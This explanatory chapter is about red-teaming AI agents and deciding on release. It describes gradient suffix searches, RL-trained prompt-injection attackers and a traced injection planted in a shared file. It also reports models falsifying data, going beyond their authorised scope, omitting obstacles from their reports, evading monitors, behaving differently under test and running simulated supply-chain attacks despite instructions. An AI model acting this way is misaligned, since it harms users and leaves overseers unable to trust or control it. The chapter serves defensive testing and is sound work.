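#### Rewriting and gradients

Using one model to attack another goes back to 2022, when Perez and colleagues had a language model write test questions for a chatbot. In the same year, Ganguli and colleagues published a large collection of attacks written by people. In newer methods, the attacking model also reads the target's response before it tries again. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) compared an attacker that revised its attempts this way with one that made the same number of independent attempts. The attacker that revised did better, and its lead grew with the number of queries.

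This kind of search needs no training, but it normally starts from nothing on each new task. The system in *Agent Against Agent* (2026) therefore keeps a library of strategies that worked and updates it across tasks and target models.

A search guided by gradients uses the model's weights to calculate which changes to the text would help most. In 2023 Zou and colleagues used this to find short strings that make a chat model start answering a harmful request. The program looks for a string *s* that minimises:

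*L*(*s*) = −Σᵢ log *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *s*, *y*₁ … *y*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *x* is the request, *y* is the opening of the reply that the attacker wants, *y*ᵢ is its *i*-th token, and *p* is the probability the model gives to that token. *L* is low when the model is likely to begin its reply with *y*. The model may still refuse a sentence later, so testers have to read the full reply.

The method takes a lot of compute. Its standard form uses 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to find a string of 20 tokens. Nasr and colleagues call current gradient methods unreliable for language models and generally recommend the other methods, although their own gradient method succeeded on 96% of test prompts against one defence. The email agent's testers couldn't use a gradient method because they don't have the model's weights.

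#### Training an attacker

In reinforcement learning, the attacking model practises on many tasks, and training makes its successful attacks more likely. *PISmith* (2026) describes such an attacker for prompt injection. Training adjusts the attacker's weights φ to maximise:

average of *r*(*M*(*x*, *c* ⊕ *p*), *g*), with *p* drawn from π_φ

The attacking model π_φ writes a text *p*, which the program inserts into a document *c*. The target *M* receives the user's request *x* and this document. The reward *r* is 1 if the target's response achieves the attacker's goal *g*, and 0 otherwise. For each task, the program draws a group of *K* texts and compares their rewards, so it can learn only from groups in which some texts succeed and others fail.

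This is a problem when the target is strong, as *Climbing the Hill* (2026) explains. If each text succeeds with probability *s*, the chance that a group contains both outcomes is:

1 − (1 − *s*)ᴷ − *s*ᴷ

With groups of eight and a success rate of 20%, about 83% of groups are informative. At a success rate of 0.1%, fewer than 1% are, and the attacker hardly improves. When such a search fails, it may therefore only mean that the attacker never began to learn. The paper uses a curriculum to address this, training the attacker on easier cases before harder ones.

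OpenAI avoided the problem by training attacker and defender together. Its attacker, GPT-Red, began as a copy of GPT-5.5. In each round, it could change one thing that an outsider could plausibly control, such as one search result or the body of an email. It tested drafts on the defender before submitting a final version. GPT-Red received a reward if the attack worked and followed the rules, while the defender received one for resisting the attack and finishing its task. Few other companies could afford this training, which took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models.

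Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-Red on scenarios from a public competition in late 2025, with GPT-5.1 as the target. It succeeded in far more of them than the human contestants had. After practising on a simulation, it also attacked an AI agent running a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at that price, and cancel another customer's order.

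#### Many copies of one attack

A trained attacker that finds one good trick tends to keep using it. Wallace and colleagues saw this when they trained an attacker against a single defender, and using many different defenders reduced the repetition. The repetition matters because developers often train their agents on attacks a program has found, as *PIPETTE* (2026) describes, and thousands of rewordings of one trick may teach an agent to resist only that trick.

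Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports that the same study tested this with two attackers. PISmith broke into 69% of 560 practice tasks and collected 7,132 attacks that worked on a small model, Qwen3-4B. RL-Hammer broke into 33% and collected 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and attacked both copies with methods they hadn't seen. At worst, the copy trained on the larger collection failed on 19 of 40 tasks, and the other failed on 11. A difference of eight tasks could be luck, but the larger collection also gave the weaker defence in two of the other three set-ups.

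A red team report should count techniques as well as successful attacks. A person can usually sort a few hundred successful attacks by technique in a day or two. PIPETTE sorts them automatically and gives its attacker an extra reward for a new technique.

#### People against programs

In 2025, people were still better than machines at finding weaknesses. In a contest run by Nasr and colleagues, more than 500 participants together broke every scenario in a selection, while an automated search broke 69% of them. GPT-Red's results from July 2026 suggest that machines had the advantage. Neither comparison is quite fair, because the first set hundreds of people against one program, and in the second, GPT-Red could often see the defender's token probabilities during training, which outsiders can't. Wallace and colleagues also say that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red never tries.

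If a team has two weeks, it makes sense for people to look for new kinds of failure and for a program to test for each kind using different wordings, files and tools.

### Following an injection through an agent

A successful injection can end in a tool call, a structured request for other software to do something. Testers can use a harmless example to trace an injection as far as the tool call.

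Suppose testers put a delivery schedule in the email agent's shared folder. Among the dates, they insert an instruction for any assistant that reads the schedule to create a calendar entry called "Marker 47". An employee then asks the agent when the next delivery is due.

1. The agent calls its search tool, which returns the full text of the schedule.
2. The model receives the employee's question and the schedule as one run of text.
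3. The model writes its next step. If the injection works, this is a call to the calendar tool with the title "Marker 47".
4. The agent's software checks whether the call is permitted and carries it out.
5. The agent tells the employee the delivery date and perhaps doesn't mention the calendar.

If no entry appears, the testers still need the log to find out why. The search may not have found the schedule, the model may have ignored the sentence, or the software may have blocked the call. Only the second outcome is evidence that the model resists injection, and the first is not evidence about security. A fair test therefore counts only the runs in which the agent read the planted text.

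Most employees see only an agent's final answer, so Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, required attacks to stay hidden. In one scenario, a marketing email gets an assistant to mark an urgent message about a contract as read and leave it out of its summary, so the user misses the deadline. A program checked whether the agent had made the harmful tool call, and in most scenarios a language model also judged whether the final answer revealed the attack.

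### Two public competitions

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes what was then the largest public competition in attacking AI agents. The security company Gray Swan ran it in March and April 2025, with sponsors that included the UK's AISI and several AI developers. Almost 2,000 people competed for prizes worth $171,800 by attacking agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces. More than 62,000 of their roughly 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%. Participants got every model to break every kind of rule at least once.

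Indirect injection succeeded in 27.1% of user sessions, while asking the agent directly succeeded in 5.7%. For forbidden actions, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. These rates are higher than 3.4% because a session can include several attempts. Many attacks were also reusable. One template, in which an attacker only had to change the task, made Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google model, break the rules in 58% of the scenarios.

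Dziemian and colleagues describe Gray Swan's next competition, which took place in late 2025 and covered only indirect injection. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded more often against agents that called ordinary tools (4.8%) than against those that operated a computer screen (3.1%) or wrote code (2.5%).

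Although the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 was only 0.5%, contestants still broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios. For every model, the number of successes kept rising in step with the number of attempts, with no sign that contestants were running out of attacks. However, contestants could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which tool call they needed. Criminals normally wouldn't have this information, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks with a single message.

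They also replayed 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the others, but none that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, succeeded on Opus 4.5. A company that tests its agent on a cheap model may therefore collect attacks that reveal little about the model it will release.

The competition has continued through 2026, with rounds in the first quarter, April, June, July and August, according to *Beam Model Technical Report*. Gray Swan has also organised a three-week bug bounty for finished agents, including their surrounding software.

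### What system cards report

A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. Injection results in these cards are hard to compare, even for a single model. These published rates for Opus 4.5 come from Dziemian and colleagues, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and Anthropic.

| Test of Claude Opus 4.5 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Public competition | 0.5% of attempts |
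| Replay of attacks that had worked on some model | 2.5% of attacks |
| Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks | 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% within ten, 63% within 100 |
| Web browsing, with an attacker that adapts | 8.0% of attacks |
| The same, with improved safeguards around the model | 1.4% of attacks |

Newer models do better. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes the card for Opus 5, which gives attack success rates of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts on a later Gray Swan benchmark. The rates for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, were 0.5% and 5.5%. The attacks were different, so these figures are not directly comparable with those in the table.

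For web browsing, the card reports no successful attack in 129 scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* explains that this holds only with two protections, one that scans incoming text and one that blocks dangerous actions. Without them, the attack success rate was 3.7%, higher than the 0.93% for the smaller Sonnet 5. An agent that fails in 2% of such scenarios would have about a 7% chance of passing all 129, so the result doesn't establish that the problem is solved. A company that uses Opus 5 in its own software doesn't automatically get the protections in Anthropic's products.

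Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports similar or better results than Opus 5 on every injection test. It also reports that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested as an agent. An agent that resists injected text may therefore still comply with a dishonest user. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announces newer models, released in November 2026, so a buyer should look up the card for the exact model on offer.

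OpenAI's and Anthropic's results for GPT-5.6 are harder to reconcile, because one test shows clear progress over earlier models and the other shows almost none. Wallace and colleagues, who used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, report steady progress from one GPT model to the next, with GPT-Red succeeding on fewer than 4% of attempts against GPT-5.6. In the Anthropic card that Schneier quotes, attackers given 15 attempts broke the strongest version of GPT-5.6 20.0% of the time, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5.5. The success rates themselves don't conflict, because 15 attempts with a 1.5% chance each would succeed at least once about 20% of the time. The difference in progress may arise because GPT-5.6 improved mainly at resisting the kind of attack that GPT-Red makes. Each company also published the test that favours its own model, so a comparison by an outsider would be more convincing than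 either.

### Static and adaptive tests

A static test uses a fixed list of attacks, while in an adaptive test the attackers know how the defence works and change their attacks to get past it. A defence can pass a static test by recognising the listed attacks or similar ones, but a real attacker has no reason to use only those.

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. They attacked each defence with the method most likely to work against it, using gradients, reinforcement learning or a search in which a model rewrites the attacks, and did not tightly limit computation. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time.

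| Type of defence | Example | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 2% | 96% |
| A separate detector | PIGuard | – | 71% |
| A hidden second run of the model | MELON | – | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

(The rates are shares of test cases in which the attack succeeded. A dash means that the comparison doesn't include a matching figure here.)

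The defences were tested on different benchmarks, so the table can't be used to rank them. The attackers also had advantages, such as the search against the detectors receiving the detector's confidence score after every try, which few real products reveal. Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken, but didn't measure how much effort a criminal would need to break it. They still consider detectors useful against careless attackers.

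Some later defences have held up better against attackers that adapt. In PIPETTE's tests, attackers that revised their texts for around 250 tries succeeded on at most 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. The protected version of Qwen3-4B also completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the unprotected version (65% against 62%). Ordinary tasks matter because a defence can also block attacks by making the agent useless. Under one attack, an agent behind a detector called PromptGuard finished only 16% of its users' tasks because the detector discarded the documents the agent needed.

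The two kinds of test gave different results for GPT-5.6. It resisted every human attack that OpenAI replayed from the 2025 competition, but only between just over half and 89% when tested with the strongest attacks and the unfamiliar tasks that Wallace and colleagues had kept out of its training. Nasr also co-wrote the GPT-Red study, which was partly a response to the problem he had described. However, OpenAI's own staff ran these tests on GPT-5.6, and PIPETTE's results come from small models. A contest like the one Nasr and colleagues ran, with hundreds of outside attackers, would test both defences more convincingly.

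Systems such as CaMeL limit what an agent can do with untrusted text, so they don't depend on the model recognising an attack. An attacker who adapts has to find a gap in the rules instead of a better wording. For the email agent, a rule that contracts never go to outside addresses would still hold even if a malicious email completely misled the model, as long as the software enforcing the rule has no flaw.

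The testers should finish the defence first, then give the attackers a full description of it and time to work on it. The fixed list is still useful afterwards, because running it after every update takes minutes and shows whether an old weakness has returned.

### Testing the pipeline with planted samples

The company can also test its own data checks and plugin reviews by planting harmless test items and counting how many get through. Researchers have measured individual filters and scanners this way, but no one seems to have published results for one company's whole chain of checks.

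1. Choose the kinds of attack that matter most, and make about 100 items of each kind. A document might state a made-up rule about a product that doesn't exist. A skill might try to open a fake password file and contact a server that the company owns.
2. Keep a secret list of the items' checksums. If every item contains the same visible code, a filter may catch the code and the result will be too good.
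3. Send the items in by the normal route, for example through a contractor's account or as an employee's request for a new plugin. Don't put them on the open web or a public registry, where strangers could pick them up.
4. Include ordinary items that nobody has tampered with, to measure false alarms.
5. Record which check caught each item and whether anybody acted on the alert.
6. Run the data checks on a copy of the dataset and delete the copy afterwards, so that no planted document reaches training. Install planted plugins only in a sandbox.

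Suppose the checks catch 150 of 200 planted documents. Recall is 75%, and the usual margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.06

The true figure is therefore probably within 6 percentage points of 75%, but only for documents like those planted. The figures for individual kinds of document can be very different from the overall one.

| Planted documents | Caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|
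| 100 with a made-up trigger word | 95 | 95%, give or take 4 points |
| 100 that state a rule in fluent prose | 55 | 55%, give or take 10 points |
| All 200 | 150 | 75%, give or take 6 points |

An attacker who knew this would write fluent prose, so the company should plan for 55% or less. The figure could be much lower for a kind of poison that nobody planted, such as the hidden preferences of Phantom Transfer.

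The order of the checks can also distort the results. If the first filter removes 140 of the 150 documents, later checks will look almost useless, even if they would have caught the same 140 on their own. Running every check once on the full set of samples shows which ones the company could do without.

The planted samples are a static test unless someone adapts them. A tester who knows the filters can rewrite each document that was caught until it passes, noting how many revisions it needed. For plugins, the tester can change one harmless line in a plugin the company has approved and check whether any machine installs the new version without approval.

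## Measuring red team results and deciding on release

Suppose the email agent's testers send it 300 malicious emails and the marked contract never gets out. The product manager, who has to decide on release, sees an attack success rate of 0%. That figure is useful only if the report also gives:

- the number of attempts per task, and whether the rate is a share of attempts or of tasks
- the attackers' effort in hours, queries and computing costs, and what they knew about the defences
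- who or what judged the successes, and how often that judge is wrong
- the exact version tested, including its instructions, tools and safeguards

The same model can score very differently on different red team tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of automated indirect injections, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The card also describes a Gray Swan test in which attackers with 15 attempts per scenario succeeded 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against Sol. A failure rate of 0.21% per attempt would grow to only about 3% over 15 attempts, so the rest of the difference between Astra's results probably comes from the attacks, which Gray Swan selected from its public competitions.

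### What no successes in 300 attempts means

If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, *n* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a rate of 1%, 300 attempts all fail about 5% of the time. After 300 failures, the testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. In general:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

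To bring the upper limit on the attack success rate down to 0.1%, testers would need about 3,000 failed attempts in a row. A 1% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying, because the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the success rate per attempt.

| Rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
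| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Practically 100% |

Small tests can miss rare failures. Apollo Research, an outside tester, gave Astra a simulated research task 10,000 times, and Astra falsified data in 17 runs, or 0.17%. With only 100 runs, Apollo would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsified data. In another 20,000 runs, the prompt explained the harm false data would do, and Astra falsified nothing. That puts the rate below about 0.015%, but only for this task and this prompt.

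### When attempts depend on one another

Three hundred emails from one tester are rarely 300 independent attempts. Suppose the tester has ten ideas and writes 30 versions of each. If all versions of an idea succeed or fail together, the tester has in effect made ten attempts, and ten failures only put the success rate below 26%. In practice, the versions' results are only partly linked, so the proper limit is between 1% and 26%. Several testers who work separately at first will give the company more evidence from the same number of emails.

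In Gray Swan's benchmark, a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. If every task had that rate, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed on 99% of tasks, but the measured figure was 63%. Some tasks were evidently much harder than others, so applying the average rate to all of them overestimated the risk.

The formula can underestimate the chance of at least one success when the search learns from earlier attempts. Suppose an attacking model starts with a 1% chance per attempt and after 50 attempts has learned enough to reach 5%. Its chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 95%, instead of the 63% the formula gives. It can then reuse the attack that worked, so the next attempt may be almost certain to succeed. Testers should report the results of such a search as a curve showing the share of tasks broken after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 queries. They should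 also run the whole search several times from the beginning to see how much the curve varies.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A popular model may answer billions of queries a day, far more than anybody can test. One way to see further is to repeat each test query many times. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, cite a 2024 study that found predictable growth in the share of test questions on which attackers succeed as they make more attempts. Their own method forecasts the risk from the single worst query among many that nobody has tried yet:

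1. Collect a sample of queries, say 1,000, of the kind the model will receive after release.
2. For each query, estimate the probability *p* of a harmful response. The direct way is to ask the model hundreds of times. A quicker way is to calculate, from its token probabilities, how likely it is to give one particular harmful answer.
3. Convert each probability into a score: ψ = −log(−log *p*).
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line: log(share of queries that score at least ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*.
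5. Extend the line to a share of 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of queries expected after release, and convert the score there back into a probability.

Suppose the riskiest 1% of queries each have at least a 10⁻³ probability of producing harm, and the riskiest 0.1% at least 10⁻². If the line is straight, each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent by a third, as it does here from 3 to 2. The worst of 10,000 queries should then have a probability of about 10^−1.33, or 5%, and the worst of 100,000 about 10^−0.89, or 13%. A developer whose worst query in a test of 1,000 produced harm once in 100 tries would therefore have reason to expect that the worst of 100,000 would produce it about once in eight.

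Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions involving 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast how bad the worst of up to 90,000 queries would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. Underestimates, the dangerous kind of error, made up 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from all the scores. In a smaller test that used complete answers, the method was right in 75% of cases about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

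The line depends on only ten points, so another sample could give a different forecast. The method also assumes that future queries will resemble the sample, which makes it better suited to accidents in ordinary use than to attacks by somebody who changes tactics after each refusal. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses similar statistics, with estimates of each query's risk that take less compute. Its test set has 7,725 paraphrases of 309 harmful questions, with 30% used to forecast the risk of the rest. Because the split was random, nearly every question probably has paraphrases in both parts, so the forecast is easier than it would be for new questions.

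### Measuring the attacker's effort

For deliberate attacks, the effort needed to break the safeguards may be a more useful measure. Testers can record how many hours skilled people need to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards for most harmful requests instead of just one. If a new safeguard raises this from one hour to 40, the system has improved, even if the finished jailbreak works nearly every time in both cases. If testers give up after 40 hours, they should report that a jailbreak takes more than 40 hours to find, rather than call the system secure.

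The number of hours needed to find a jailbreak depends on the skills and tools of a few people, so it can drop suddenly. In February 2026, AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A company whose earlier tests found that a jailbreak took 40 hours of manual work would need to measure again. Once somebody publishes a jailbreak, the next attacker may need only minutes.

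AISI's newest figures on effort come from tests in which AI models were the attackers. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a December test on a simulated company network with strong protections and no planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal, the administrator's password hash for the research systems, in every completed run. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

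These amounts don't show what it would cost to break into a real company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network during the attack, and a router mistake gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. The network was also small and had no cloud services. The claim about "every completed run" also needs the number of runs, since ten successes out of ten would show only that the success rate is above about 74%. Even so, the plan for the email agent allowed the attacker two weeks of work, and such a plan should now include what a model could do in that time for a few hundred dollars.

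### Errors in judging

When successful attacks are rare, a judge's mistakes can outnumber them. Suppose 100 of 10,000 attempts really succeed, and an automated judge recognises 90 of these but also counts 2% of the failures as successes. It reports 288 successes, or 2.9%, and more than two thirds of them are false. If people have labelled a sample by hand, the testers can estimate the judge's recall and false positive rate, then correct the result:

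true rate = (reported rate − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

Here that gives (2.88% − 2%) ÷ (90% − 2%) = 1%. Missed successes matter just as much when the reported result is zero. If the judge recognises only half of the real successes, 300 apparent failures provide about as much evidence as 150 would from a judge that missed none, and the upper limit doubles to 2%.

Simple scoring rules can produce both false positives and false negatives. In their test with complete answers, Jones and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if it contained a certain keyword. This rule would flag a refusal that mentioned the word and miss harmful instructions that avoided it. Similarly, a program that checks only whether an agent reached its goal can miss that the agent cheated. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers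 should therefore read a random sample of the reported failures and, if there are few enough, every reported success.

#### Models that recognise a test

A correct judgement can still mislead if the model recognises the test and behaves differently because of it. Apollo found that Astra's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. Apollo had only three days for its tests and concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

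OpenAI tried to make its tests more realistic by replaying 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, with another model simulating the tools. When a judge had to pick the real record from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from a perfect imitation. Astra's reasoning still showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Astra still did better than Sol after OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had shown such awareness. This check is sensible, but it can't detect a model that recognises a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

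A model that recognises a test may behave better, but it may also attack a target because it thinks the target is imaginary, as happened in the real break-ins during Anthropic's tests. Developers therefore can't assume that a model will behave better or worse after release than it did in testing.

### Repairing and retesting

If the testers find that the email agent trusts any text that looks like company procedure, the repair should cover that whole class of attack, for example with a rule in the software that no file leaves the company without approval. Then the team should:

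1. Divide the successful attacks by technique before the repair starts, and keep some techniques from the engineers.
2. Make the repair and replay the known attacks, to find out whether it works at all.
3. Try the hidden techniques, to find out whether it works on more than the examples.
4. Let the attackers study the repair and spend as much effort on it as they did the first time.
5. Run ordinary tasks too, and count harmless requests that the agent now refuses or gets wrong.
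6. Replace the hidden techniques after a few rounds, because repeated repairs will gradually fit them too.

OpenAI follows part of this procedure for jailbreaks. In the fixed tests, half of the prompts came from an attacking model that had not supplied training data. OpenAI also measured whether Astra refused harmless requests, and reports that Astra improved on both measures.

Retests need enough attempts to show a difference. If attackers succeed in 5 of 100 attempts before a repair and 1 of 100 after it, the improvement could easily be luck. If the repair did nothing, each of the six successes would be equally likely to fall in either round, and there would be an 11% chance of seeing at most one in the second.

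A weakness that seems harmless alone may also need repair. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent and at first thought attackers couldn't use them. CAISI's testers then combined the flaws with an injection that took over the agent, and got past the protections about half the time. This let them control the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonate the user on other websites.

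### The release of GPT-6 Astra

AISI tested Astra before release by simulating a situation that had already led to real incidents. An agent had a difficult security task, earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other models simulated all the tools, so nothing real was at risk. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on outside software in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* adds that GPT-5.5 had a smaller set of tests. AISI had switched off the cyber classifiers meant to block such attacks.

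OpenAI's own tests mostly favoured Astra.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | What the test can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI: completed a simulated supply chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% | How often this would happen outside a simulation, or with classifiers on |
| OpenAI: attacked a planted forbidden target during a very hard task | 55.4% | 0% | Whether Astra respects other limits, since the test had only two planted services |
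| OpenAI: looked for a way around a warning | 64% | 19% | What it does when the stakes are high |
| OpenAI: caused unintended harm in office tasks, with rules on when to ask | 8.0% | 3.0% | The rate in normal use, since the tasks were deliberately tricky |
| OpenAI: serious misbehaviour in replayed coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% | The rate for customers, whose tasks differ from those of OpenAI's staff |

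The results can all be correct. OpenAI's training had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions, and its effect may have carried over to a planted target but not to what looked like the open internet. Astra is also more capable than Sol, so it may complete more of the attacks it starts. The rate of completed attacks depends on both willingness and skill, so testers should report attempted attacks separately.

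The instructions had a large effect. According to OpenAI's card, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, but in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more clearly. The second result is compatible with a true rate from about 0.05% to 1.4%. The 12% rate is well below the 29.2% in AISI's later announcement. Chance can't explain so large a gap between two samples of this size from the same test, so the tasks, the settings or the definition of an attack probably differed. Anyone who quotes either figure should name its source.

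OpenAI knew the results in Astra's card when it released the model on 3 September 2026. It had already decided that Astra reached its Critical level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. Under OpenAI's rules, this level requires stronger safeguards but doesn't forbid release. In explaining the decision, OpenAI said the safeguards must protect against criminals who use the model and unauthorised actions by the model itself.

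OpenAI therefore gave a limited set of organisations access to Astra first, then expanded it to paying customers over the following days. According to *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better* in The Indian Express, the public version helps with secure code review but refuses more advanced requests, such as writing a working demonstration of an exploit. OpenAI also monitors all outside use in which Astra has access to tools.

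AISI's test shows what could happen if these protections failed, so the 29.2% is not an estimate of what customers would see. The test also doesn't show that the protections work. OpenAI admits that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when instructed to, and that its reasoning reveals misbehaviour less often than earlier models' reasoning did. The decision to release therefore relied on several layers of protection, at least one of which was getting weaker.

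### GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2

On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and reporting what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that Jain also described a trade-off, in which the model gave up less easily on hard tasks but sometimes went ahead without asking permission.

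The press reports give no scores and no threshold, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short. Some mention AISI's test alongside the decision, but AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had by then resumed training its most capable models, with their internet access cut off. thezvi's blog commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the new system card, which reports that GPT-6.2 performed about as well as GPT-6 on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It was also less resistant to jailbreaks, and OpenAI responded by adjusting which high-risk requests the model refuses.

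Honest reporting was one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 had failed. GPT-6.2 may have reported much more honestly than GPT-6.1 and only slightly less honestly than GPT-6, which would make the decisions consistent, but nobody outside OpenAI can check this without a published threshold.

### Fixed thresholds or judgement

A company that sets a threshold before testing can't easily rationalize a bad result the week before a launch. Its staff know what they have to achieve, and outsiders can see whether it kept its commitment. Delays are also easier to defend to customers and investors, because the company can point to a rule it announced months earlier.

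A release threshold covers only the risks somebody thought to measure. AISI built its supply chain test in response to recent incidents, so a threshold written a year earlier would probably have left out that risk. A single number also ignores severity. One successful attack on widely used software in 500 attempts could harm thousands of companies, while one leaked price list in 100 attempts is a nuisance. A company can also meet a threshold by choosing weak attackers for its tests.

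A badly written threshold can also fail for statistical reasons. If a rule allows release when attackers succeed in at most 1% of 300 attempts, an agent with a true attack success rate of 2% would pass about 15% of the time. A better rule requires the upper confidence limit on the success rate to be below 1%, which means no successes in 300 attempts, or at most three in about 775.

People using their judgement can consider new kinds of evidence, such as a model often recognizing that it is being tested, or a near miss that isn't counted as a success. But they usually work for the company that wants to release the product, and they can interpret "not quite good enough" however suits them.

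Thresholds and judgement work best together if judgement can only make the decision stricter. For the email agent, the company could refuse release if the upper limit for contract leaks is above 1%, if a skilled team finds a general method within 40 hours, or if the agent fails more than 5% of ordinary tasks. The product manager could still delay a version that passes, for any good reason, but could not release a version that fails until it has been repaired and fully retested. If the company later decides that a threshold was wrong, it can change the threshold for the next version and publish the reason.
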